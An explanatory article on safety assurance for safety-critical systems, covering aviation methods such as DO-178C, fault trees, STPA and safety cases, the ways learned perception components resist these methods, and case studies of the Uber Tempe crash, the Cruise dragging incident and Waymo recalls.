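# AI in safety-critical systems: the technical safety problems, and how assured autonomy relates to AI safety

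## What is a safety-critical system, and how is its safety normally assured?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure may cause death, injury or serious damage to property or the environment. Examples include aircraft controls, railway signals, reactor shutdown systems and infusion pumps. Because engineers cannot rule out failure entirely, they try to show, before anyone depends on the system, that dangerous failures will be rare enough to accept. Assurance means both justified confidence that the system is acceptably safe and the work of producing that confidence.

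Civil aviation has one of the most demanding forms of safety assurance, and the software that controls a thrust reverser is an example. A thrust reverser redirects an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after touchdown. If it opens in the air, the aircraft can crash, so the software blocks the pilot's command to open it until the aircraft is on the ground. Programmers wrote this software by hand, and none of it learns from data.

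A hazard is a state of the system that, in some conditions, leads to harm. In this example, the hazard is a reverser open in flight. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a method described below, warn analysts not to confuse hazards with their causes, such as a broken lock on the reverser. A wet runway is neither a hazard nor a cause, since it is part of the environment and no designer controls it. Risk combines how bad a harm is with how often it happens. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, treat risk as the product of the two, so for a given severity, limiting the risk means limiting the frequency.

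A system's safety depends on where it operates. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a humanoid robot that might work in a factory or in a retirement home, where the hazards would be different. Developers of automated cars therefore write down an operational design domain, the conditions (roads, weather, speeds) in which the system is meant to work. The closest equivalent for an airliner is the operating envelope in its flight manual.

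### From a hazard to a target

In the United States, the main guidance on aircraft systems is *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil aviation regulator. The manufacturer first lists each system's functions and works out what would happen if each one were lost, malfunctioned or operated at the wrong time. Engineers then rate each of these "failure conditions" by its effect on the aircraft, the people aboard and the crew's ability to cope, and the rating determines how rare the condition must be.

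It also determines how strictly the manufacturer must develop the software involved. The industry standard for airborne software, DO-178C, has five levels. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) matches these levels to the severity classes, and Ansys' *What is DO-178C* gives the number of objectives developers must meet at each one.

| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
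|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries; much higher crew workload | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
| Minor | Discomfort; slightly higher crew workload | about 10⁻³ or less | D | 26 |
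| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no requirement | E | 0 |

The target for each catastrophic failure condition, no more than one in a billion flight hours, comes from rough estimates. According to the FAA, British regulators certifying Concorde put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore set a limit of one per ten million hours for all system causes together. Because it was impractical to check the combined total for a whole aircraft, they assumed that no design had more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁷/100, or 10⁻⁹, per flight hour for each. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft built under it have had an acceptable safety record, and does not treat it as a forecast of the accident rate.

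A low calculated probability of failure is not enough by itself, because the FAA's rule also requires that no single failure be catastrophic. Designers have to assume that any one part will fail on any flight, and provide a backup, a barrier or a way for the part to fail harmlessly.

### Requirements, code and tests

Engineers derive requirements from the hazard and its target. The central requirement for the reverser is that it must not open unless the aircraft is on the ground. But a computer cannot detect this directly, so the specification has to name signals that stand in for it, such as weight on the wheels and wheel speed.

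Validation then checks whether the requirements, if met, would make the aircraft safe in the environment it flies in. Verification checks whether the specification and the finished product meet the requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that verification can in principle be exact, whereas validation depends on assumptions about the environment, which they think are often the most error-prone part of the process.

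Software needs separate treatment because it does not wear out. Engineers can estimate a lock's failure rate from other locks, but a programming mistake is present from the first day and takes effect whenever particular inputs occur. Testers could once find such mistakes in simple devices by testing them exhaustively. The FAA accepts that this is impossible or impractical for complex, integrated systems, and relies instead on development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation.

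The DO-178C levels determine how much of that work is required. *Explicate '78*, a NASA study for the FAA (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), describes what each level adds. At level D, developers trace the software's high-level requirements to those of the system and show that the running program satisfies them. Level C adds detailed low-level requirements, checks on the source code, and a measure of whether the tests have exercised every statement. At level B, the tests must also exercise the outcomes of each decision in the code, and many of the checks must be independent, which in practice means that someone other than the author reviews the work. Level A requires independence for more of the checks and even stricter test coverage. Developers also trace the code back to the requirements. Code that traces to no requirement is a warning sign, and someone has to show that it does no harm.

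DO-178C's levels do not supply a failure rate. Holloway and Graydon tried to reconstruct the reasoning that leads from the standard's objectives to the conclusion that the software is acceptably safe, and for most steps they found no stated reason why the listed objectives should suffice. The standard's authority seems to come more from experience than from derivation. This makes it hard to show that a substitute for one of its steps does the same job, because nobody has written down what the original step was meant to achieve.

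The manufacturer then tests the system on the real computer, in simulators and in flight before it enters service. No test programme is long enough to observe a failure rate of one in a billion hours directly, so the manufacturer keeps collecting evidence after approval. Airlines report incidents, investigators look for causes, and the FAA can order corrections or ground a fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. The estimates are sometimes badly wrong. Leveson and Thomas cite a lithium-ion aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in ten million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

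### Fault trees

Engineers commonly draw a fault tree to find out whether a design meets its safety target. Ericson (1999) traces the technique to H. Watson and A. Mearns at Bell Labs, who developed it around 1961 to evaluate the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. Boeing was using it on commercial aircraft by about 1966. The analyst puts the unwanted event at the top and works downwards, asking what could cause each event. The analyst joins the causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough, or with an AND gate if they must occur together.

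Suppose that a reverser can open in flight only if a false "open" command occurs and a mechanical lock has already failed without anyone noticing. That is an AND gate, and one pair of figures from a worked example by the FAA fits it well. Let the false command have a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour and the flight last 2.5 hours. Let the lock fail at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, with mechanics inspecting it every 1,000 hours. Then:

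- false command during the flight: 10⁻⁷ × 2.5 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷
- lock already broken: 4 × 10⁻⁶ × 1,000 = 4 × 10⁻³
- both together: 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour

The probability of both failures occurring together is under one in a billion, but the design still doesn't meet the FAA's requirements. The FAA also caps the probability of a hidden failure of this kind at one in a thousand, because once the lock is broken, a single further fault would cause a disaster. Inspecting the lock every 250 hours would bring the probability of a hidden failure down to the cap. The FAA prefers a design that reveals the failure immediately or, failing that, one that tests the lock automatically.

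Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. One fire might burn through both circuits, or one mechanic might make the same mistake on both. If the applicant cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA therefore treats the set as a single failure, and no single failure is allowed to be catastrophic. Much of the work in a real assessment goes into checking independence. Engineers look at which components are close together in each zone of the aircraft, what a burst tyre could hit, and which parts share a design or a supplier.

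### Accidents in which nothing breaks

A fault tree covers only the failures the analyst thinks to list, and some accidents involve no failure. Leveson and Thomas describe a landing on a very wet runway. The wheels slid on the water, the signals that indicate "on the ground" did not appear, and the software kept the thrust reversers shut, as specified. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill. In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev touched down softly in a crosswind, and the weight-on-wheels switches did not trigger. The pilots, expecting the reversers to open as usual, applied high engine power, and the aircraft accelerated until it hit a highway embankment. In both cases the software had passed verification, or could have. The mistake was assuming that an aircraft on the ground always produces those signals, an assumption that validation is meant to check.

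System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a four-step method for finding such cases before they happen. It treats safety as a control problem, and the analyst looks for unsafe commands whether or not a part is broken.

1. Name the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the constraint that rules out each hazard. "Aircraft leaves the runway" becomes "aircraft must stay on the runway".
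2. Draw the control structure: who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback comes back. For the reverser this includes the pilots, the control software, the reverser mechanism and the wheel sensors.
3. Go through each command and ask when it would be unsafe. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways: a necessary command is missing, an unsafe one is given, a command comes too early or too late, or it stops too soon or lasts too long.
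4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about, through wrong feedback, a bad requirement, a broken part or a confused operator, and turn the answers into new requirements.

Applied to the reverser, the third step identifies "software opens the reverser in flight", which the fault tree already covered, and "software does not open the reverser after landing". Asking how the second could happen with every component working leads fairly directly to a wheel sliding on water.

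Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. They are promoting their own method, and their handbook cites only workshop presentations for this claim, so it may not hold for every comparison. The accidents are enough to support the more modest claim that a search confined to broken parts will miss some causes. However, STPA does not produce a probability, so a manufacturer with a target of 10⁻⁹ to meet still needs a fault tree or something like it.

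### The safety case

By this stage the manufacturer has analyses, test results and inspection records that may run to thousands of pages, and somebody has to explain why they add up to a safe aircraft. A safety case is that explanation: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. For the reverser, a very small one might read:

- Claim: within its approved operating conditions, the reverser will open in flight no more than about once in a billion flight hours.
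- Argument: it can open only if a false command and a failed lock coincide, and these are independent and sufficiently rare.
- Evidence: the fault tree and its failure data, the study of shared causes, the software verification results and the lock inspection records.

In a full safety case, each part of the argument becomes a smaller claim with its own argument and evidence, and those arguments are broken down in the same way. The author also states the assumptions. Holloway and Graydon give the example of assuming that the developers have identified all credible hazards. A case that is otherwise well constructed can still fail because that assumption is wrong. Holloway and Graydon deliberately leave words such as "compelling" and "valid" out of their definition of a safety case, because a bad safety case is still a safety case and readers must be free to judge it bad.

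### Components that learn

The process above assumes that people write down what the software should do and then write the software. A neural network is instead trained. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. To train a network to recognise runways, developers collect many images that people have labelled "runway" or "no runway". They run an image through the network and compute the loss L, a number that measures how far the output is from the label. Backpropagation then calculates how L would change if each weight w changed slightly, and the training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss: new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. In reinforcement learning, rewards for good outcomes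 replace the labels. According to Wang and Englander's *IAA Report on AI Safety and Assurance*, the cycle may run millions of times, and the largest networks have billions of weights. The network's behaviour depends on these weights, but no engineer can trace a given weight back to a requirement, which is the underlying reason such components are hard to fit into the process above.

Assured autonomy is the engineering field concerned with establishing justified confidence in systems that act with little human supervision, including those with learned components. AI safety is a research field that grew, largely separately, out of concern about very capable AI and now also covers current models.

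## Why do learned components defeat the usual methods?

In 2019 SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation electronics, formed a joint committee on machine learning. The committee first compared existing aviation standards with the way developers build learned components. It published the result as a "statement of concerns", *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), numbered AIR6988 by SAE and ER-022 by EUROCAE. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a later presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the FAA, summarises the conflict. Classical assurance assumes that engineers start from knowledge they can write down as requirements and models, that people design software for others to read and audit, and that the source code traces to requirements. A learned component gets its behaviour from data,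 people cannot directly understand the resulting design, and nobody can trace its details to what the aircraft needs. The committee concluded that the traditional methods do not provide enough confidence on their own, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

### The missing specification

Engineers found "on the ground" awkward to specify for the thrust reverser, but they could at least name signals to stand in for it. A pedestrian detector receives a grid of numbers from a camera, and nobody can write down which grids show a pedestrian. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from a dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", which leaves out people a car must also avoid, such as someone lying in the road. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" improves the definition but still doesn't specify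 which pixel values show a person.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, tried partial rules for identifying pedestrians. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is very likely a pedestrian, but this rule misses a wheelchair user whose head is hidden behind a sign. An object more than eight feet tall is very likely not a pedestrian, but this rule doesn't exclude shorter objects such as dogs and dustbins. A computer also can't apply the rule about legs and arms until somebody defines "leg" and "arm" in pixels, which is the original difficulty again. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. Partial rules are still useful for checking a network's outputs, but mostly in easy cases.

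Developers use machine learning for perception largely because they cannot write a specification for it, so they supply labelled examples instead. Unlike a specification, which covers every input it describes, including ones nobody has thought of, a training set contains only the cases someone collected. Training also reduces a loss that is only a proxy for what the developers want, and a network may reduce it in ways they did not intend.

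Engineers can write a precise requirement for a detector's output. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives an example: every box the detector draws around a pedestrian must be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. A tester can check this on any image in which someone has marked the pedestrian. The requirement still relies on whoever marks the image to judge what counts as a pedestrian, and no one can check it directly on the road, where the images are unmarked.

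Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of the usual process still applies. They went through the 83 software methods in ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, and weighted the verification and testing methods by how strongly the standard recommends them. If the code is readable but has no specification, about half of the methods in each group still apply. If there is a specification but nobody can interpret the implementation, nearly all the testing methods apply but only a quarter of the verification methods do. These figures depend on their judgement of what each method needs. They also did not score a component with neither a specification nor an interpretable implementation, which is the usual situation for a perception network.

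### Traceability and coverage

DO-178C uses structural coverage to find code that the tests have not exercised. Suppose the reverser software contains a branch for a failed wheel sensor, and no test reaches it. The coverage tool reports the gap, and the developers either write the missing test or ask why the branch exists.

The program that runs a neural network has hardly any branches. It repeats the same arithmetic for each layer, so every line runs on every image. *DeepXplore* (2017) reports that ten randomly chosen inputs gave 100% code coverage for every network in the study, and Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can be enough. A developer could therefore meet the coverage requirement with an image unrelated to the system's task.

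*DeepXplore* proposes counting neurons instead of lines of code, where a neuron counts as covered if some test input makes it respond strongly enough. The same ten inputs covered at most 34% of the neurons, and no more than 1.5% in networks that classify large photographs. Neuron coverage can therefore distinguish a small test set from a large one. However, one ordinary test set in the study reached 100% neuron coverage too. A neuron's strong response to an image is also no evidence that the network's answer was right.

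Traceability fails for a related reason. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) notes that reviewers can easily trace the few lines of arithmetic, but almost all of the behaviour is in the weights. The paper considers treating the weights as configuration data, which DO-178C allows developers to load separately from the code. But the standard then requires developers to verify all the behaviour the data produces, which is impossible for a large network.

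Dmitriev and colleagues find a way to satisfy every objective at level D, the level for software whose failure has minor effects. They treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, and level D has no objectives for those. So the existing standard can accommodate a network at the level where it requires the least knowledge of how the software works inside. Even the standard the joint committee is now drafting covers software only up to level C.

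### Distribution shift

If nobody can specify the behaviour or inspect the design, most of the remaining evidence is measured performance. Developers run the network on images they kept out of training and count the mistakes. The result applies to the road only if the images there are similar to the test images. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use.

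Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 images of clear daytime driving and tested them in other conditions. They scored each detector from 0 to 1, with higher scores for finding more of the real objects and making fewer false detections.

| Condition | Fall in score across the five detectors |
|---|---|
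| Fog | 0–3% |
| Snow | 16–24% |
| Rain | 19–35% |
| Night | 50–63% |

The night figure is somewhat uncertain because the score gives cars, buses, trucks and people equal weight, and the night images contained only 57 buses and 22 trucks. For the 829 people in those images, the score fell by 35–49%. The test images also came from a different dataset, so the weather was not the only change, but the score fell only slightly in fog, which suggests that the change of dataset did little harm by itself.

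Mahin and colleagues deliberately left night driving out of the training data, which no manufacturer would knowingly do. In practice, the difficulty is with conditions that nobody thought to include. Wang and Englander observe that designers of earlier autonomous systems could work with experts to list almost everything that might go wrong, then restrict the system to places where the list held. This approach worked for an autopilot in open air but works much less well on a city street.

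*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that models trained on images from across the web have already seen the blur, noise and bad weather used in earlier robustness tests. The paper therefore introduces six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and compares 58 vision models with 19 people in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best people, so it is no longer safe to assume that a network copes worse than a person with unfamiliar images, at least when the task is to name one object in a still photograph. The average model did far worse than the best ones. Web-scale training also makes assurance harder, because a tester who does not know what a model has seen can't easily tell whether a good result shows that it generalises or only that the test was familiar.

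### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network fail. The attacker can use backpropagation, as the training program does, but leaves the weights alone. Instead, the attacker calculates how each pixel value x affects the loss L and moves the pixels to increase it:

new x = x + ε × sign(∂L/∂x)

Here ε limits how far any pixel value can move. Each change is tiny, but thousands of them push the output in the same direction. Stronger attacks repeat the calculation in smaller steps.

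Researchers often test defences on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with ε set to 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The defended models in *VanillaBench* (2026) classify 82–94% of the unaltered images correctly and 27–64% under attack. The best ordinary model classifies more than 99% of the unaltered images correctly, so the defences also reduce accuracy on unaltered images. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists ten defended models from a March 2026 leaderboard, and the best of them reaches 66% under attack.

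Attacks on whole vehicles are harder. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports how well published attacks worked on commercial systems that recognize road signs. Some attacks succeeded every time against particular functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than the researchers had expected from earlier work. One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly store the location of a sign they have detected, so hiding the sign in some camera frames is not enough.

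Adversarial examples matter for assurance even if nobody attacks. They show that a network can be right about one image and wrong about another that a person can't tell apart from it, so passing a test on one input is little evidence that the network will handle similar inputs correctly. Wang and Englander add that natural conditions can produce similar failures. When there is an attacker, a failure rate measured on ordinary images doesn't predict how often the network will fail, because the attacker chooses the images.

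### Overconfidence

Unfamiliar inputs would be less dangerous if the network reported that it was unsure, since the car could then slow down. Networks do attach a confidence score to each output. A classifier commonly produces a raw score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose an image gets a raw score of 6 for "runway" and 1 for "no runway". The formula gives "runway" a probability of 0.993. If a strange image doubles both scores, the probability rises to 0.99995. The probabilities of the classes the network was trained on must add up to one, and the formula has no term for "unlike anything in the training data".

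A detector is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the detections to which it gives 80% confidence are correct. Mahin and colleagues grouped detections by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. For DETR, a detector built on the transformer architecture, the gap was 0.44 in clear weather and 0.58 at night. This measure omits the gap's direction, so it does not show how much of the error was overconfidence. Three detectors from the YOLO family kept the gap below 0.03 in all conditions, but the same three lost more than half their detection score at night. The calibration measure covers only the detections a network makes, so it leaves out any pedestrian the network misses.

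The missed objects matter when developers choose a threshold, the score below which the system discards a detection. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set the threshold on clear days so that a detector would miss no more than 20% of objects. At night it missed 28–36%. Separate thresholds for night driving restored the 20% limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, and a car that braked for those would be useless. The car must also recognise which conditions it is in to use this method, and the researchers' camera-based weather estimators could not reliably identify fog. Taylor and colleagues also report from earlier work that recalibration can correct a detector's confidence scores under shift while its accuracy still falls.

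### Correlated errors

Occasional misses matter even though a car sees a pedestrian in many frames, because a detector's errors are not independent from one frame to the next. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames, and the car fails to brake only after ten misses in a row. If the errors were independent, the probability of this failure would be 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which would satisfy any safety target in use.

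But successive frames show the same person in the same coat under the same street lamp. Suppose that one pedestrian in 10,000 looks odd enough for the network to miss them every time, perhaps because they are carrying a large sheet of plywood. These people add only 0.01 percentage points to the average miss rate, which stays at about 1%. Yet the probability of missing a pedestrian in all ten frames is now at least 10⁻⁴, or 10¹⁶ times the earlier figure. A developer therefore cannot tell from the per-frame miss rate which of the two kinds of detector they have.

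Adding a second network does not necessarily help. If both networks learned from similar images, the sheet of plywood may defeat both, and an engineer who multiplies their failure rates is wrongly assuming that the failures are independent. The FAA guards against this mistake by treating possibly linked failures as one. Weather also links failures, because fog lasts for minutes or hours and a car that enters it gets a long run of difficult images. This breaks a condition of the statistical method that Taylor and colleagues use to set their thresholds. The method guarantees a limit on the expected share of missed objects, provided that the calibration images and the images in use are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

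### Compounding errors

A network that steers a car affects what its camera sees next, unlike the detector in the pedestrian example. In imitation learning, developers train a network to copy an expert's actions in the situations the expert faced. A small steering error takes the car slightly off the expert's path, where there is less training data and another error is more likely.

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell derived a bound on how bad this can get. Let ε be the network's probability of making a mistake per step in situations the expert would meet, and let T be the number of steps in a drive. The probability that the network ever makes a first mistake is at most εT. In the worst case it never recovers, and the mistake spoils up to T steps. The expected number of extra bad steps is therefore at most εT × T = εT². With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10 bad steps per drive.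 If every mistake spoiled only one step, the expected number would be 0.1. Doubling the length of the drive would double that expected number but quadruple the bound.

This is a worst case, and a car that drifts can often steer back. Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, later showed that growth can be close to linear if mistakes are recoverable and the expert also labels the situations the network gets itself into. The worst-case result is still a reason for caution about test sets recorded from human drivers, which measure ε but not what happens after the first mistake.

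### Uncertainty in the assurance argument

A mathematical guarantee does not remove these difficulties, because it depends on assumptions about the real system. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control, verification and runtime protection of computer-controlled machines. One example is that the data in use follow the same distribution as the training and calibration data. If that is false, the proof may still be correct about the model, but it no longer supports a claim about the machine. Authors often left their assumptions about sensing and perception vague, and they rarely stated their assumptions about neural networks.

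Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, trace the gaps in assurance to the causes of uncertainty in the argument for safety. Such uncertainty is harder to design around than a high failure rate. If engineers know how often a lock fails, they can inspect it more frequently or fit another. They have much less to work with if they can't say what a component ought to do with some inputs or how often those inputs will occur. Burton and colleagues take the integrity of conventional safety-critical systems as their standard and identify extensions to the usual assurance methods. They argue that combining these extensions in a single framework may help reduce the gaps.

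## What has gone wrong in service?

According to official investigations and recall filings, these weaknesses have caused problems on roads and in hospitals. A failure can start in perception, which is the system's picture of its surroundings, or in the requirements for how the system should respond to what it perceives. The fallback, which is the action the system takes when it cannot cope, can also fail, as can the people who supervise the system and the organisation that decides how to build, test and staff it. In the best-documented accidents, several of these failed together.

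### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. Uber had built the car from a Volvo SUV and employed an operator to sit at the wheel and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car's radar detected her first, then its lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

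| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between standing still and moving along the next lane |
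| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, braking withheld |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; alarm sounds and a gradual slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the wheel |

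Uber's software predicted an object's path from its type and its recent positions. Whenever the type changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it had no record of the object's movement. It also assumed that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, so even when the type stayed the same, it predicted that the woman would travel alongside the car and stay out of its way. It never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Signs at the spot prohibited crossing, but a pedestrian there was foreseeable because the strip between the carriageways had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath.

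The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then, by design, withheld braking for one second. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path while the operator took over, but it did not warn the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within set limits, including a maximum deceleration of 7 m/s². Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of a collision.

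When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. Stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration. At 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s), a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 27 metres to stop. Police estimated that this car could average 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s², which would stop it in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so if the car had braked hard at that point, it would probably still have hit her, but much more slowly than it did.

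Volvo had fitted the SUV with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes weren't able to prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its braking system on. The SUV avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors in a test of its own product, so the result is probably optimistic.

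That left the operator to intervene, but she was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and for five of the last six seconds before impact. People who monitor automation are known to have lapses of attention, but Uber had removed the second operator who used to share the task. It recorded video of its operators but rarely checked it. The NTSB attributed these conditions to an inadequate safety culture. The engineers could tolerate late braking only because they counted on the operator to intervene, and the company did little to make sure she would.

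The car's system reported no fault during the trip. As in the runway accidents that Leveson and Thomas describe, the equipment did roughly what its designers had designed it to do. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe.

### The Cruise car in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in the lane next to a Cruise car and threw her into its path. The Cruise car struck her and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the first collision. The car slowed slightly a fraction of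 a second before hitting her.

The car then failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and got its own position wrong. As a result, it tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop, and dragged her 20 feet (about six metres) underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a minor scrape, because it clears the lane, but it is dangerous when someone is under the car. Choosing between pulling over and staying stopped required correctly identifying what the car had hit, so the fallback depended on the same perception that had just failed. The FAA's rules guard against this kind of linked failure. Exponent's public report is redacted (Koopman, 2024), which limits what outsiders can learn about the three errors.

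Cruise also failed as an organisation. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one of the DMV's reasons was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Electrek (2024) reports that, according to the firm, Cruise had tried to send regulators the full 45-second video, but only part went through because of internet connectivity problems. *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (Rogerson, 2024) reports that the lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors, and blamed poor leadership and an "us-versus-them" mentality. The chief executive resigned and the company dismissed nine executives.

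### Waymo's recalls

Waymo operates the leading robotaxi service in the United States. When it finds a safety defect, it files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, and usually fixes the defect with a software update. In May 2025 it recalled the software on 1,212 cars after 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, none of which hurt anyone. Waymo had already replaced the software by the end of 2024. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the company attributes the collisions to how the system detected the barriers or how it responded to them.

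The school-bus recall of December 2025 covered 3,067 cars, and Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars have a rule against blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the red lights were still flashing. The same rule had not caused this behaviour before the release, so miles driven on the older software were poor evidence about the new version.

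Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and had updated every car by 17 November. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying the update had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations had happened after it. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That period includes the summer holidays, so the lack of citations is weaker evidence than it first appears.

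On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car approached a flooded road in San Antonio. It correctly detected water that might be too deep to cross, but responded wrongly by slowing down and driving in, and the flood swept it away. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain by using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

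Waymo opened driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said then that on freeways "the edge cases are different", and an engineering director mentioned construction and police activity, as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Both caused problems within a year. In April 2026 six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones, and on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo paused freeway driving, updated the software and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

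Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo recorded eight more cases of cars entering closed freeway lanes. On 5 November three cars entered a construction zone on US 101, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo tightened its operating limits on 6 November, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Two days later the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV said these incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over the ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

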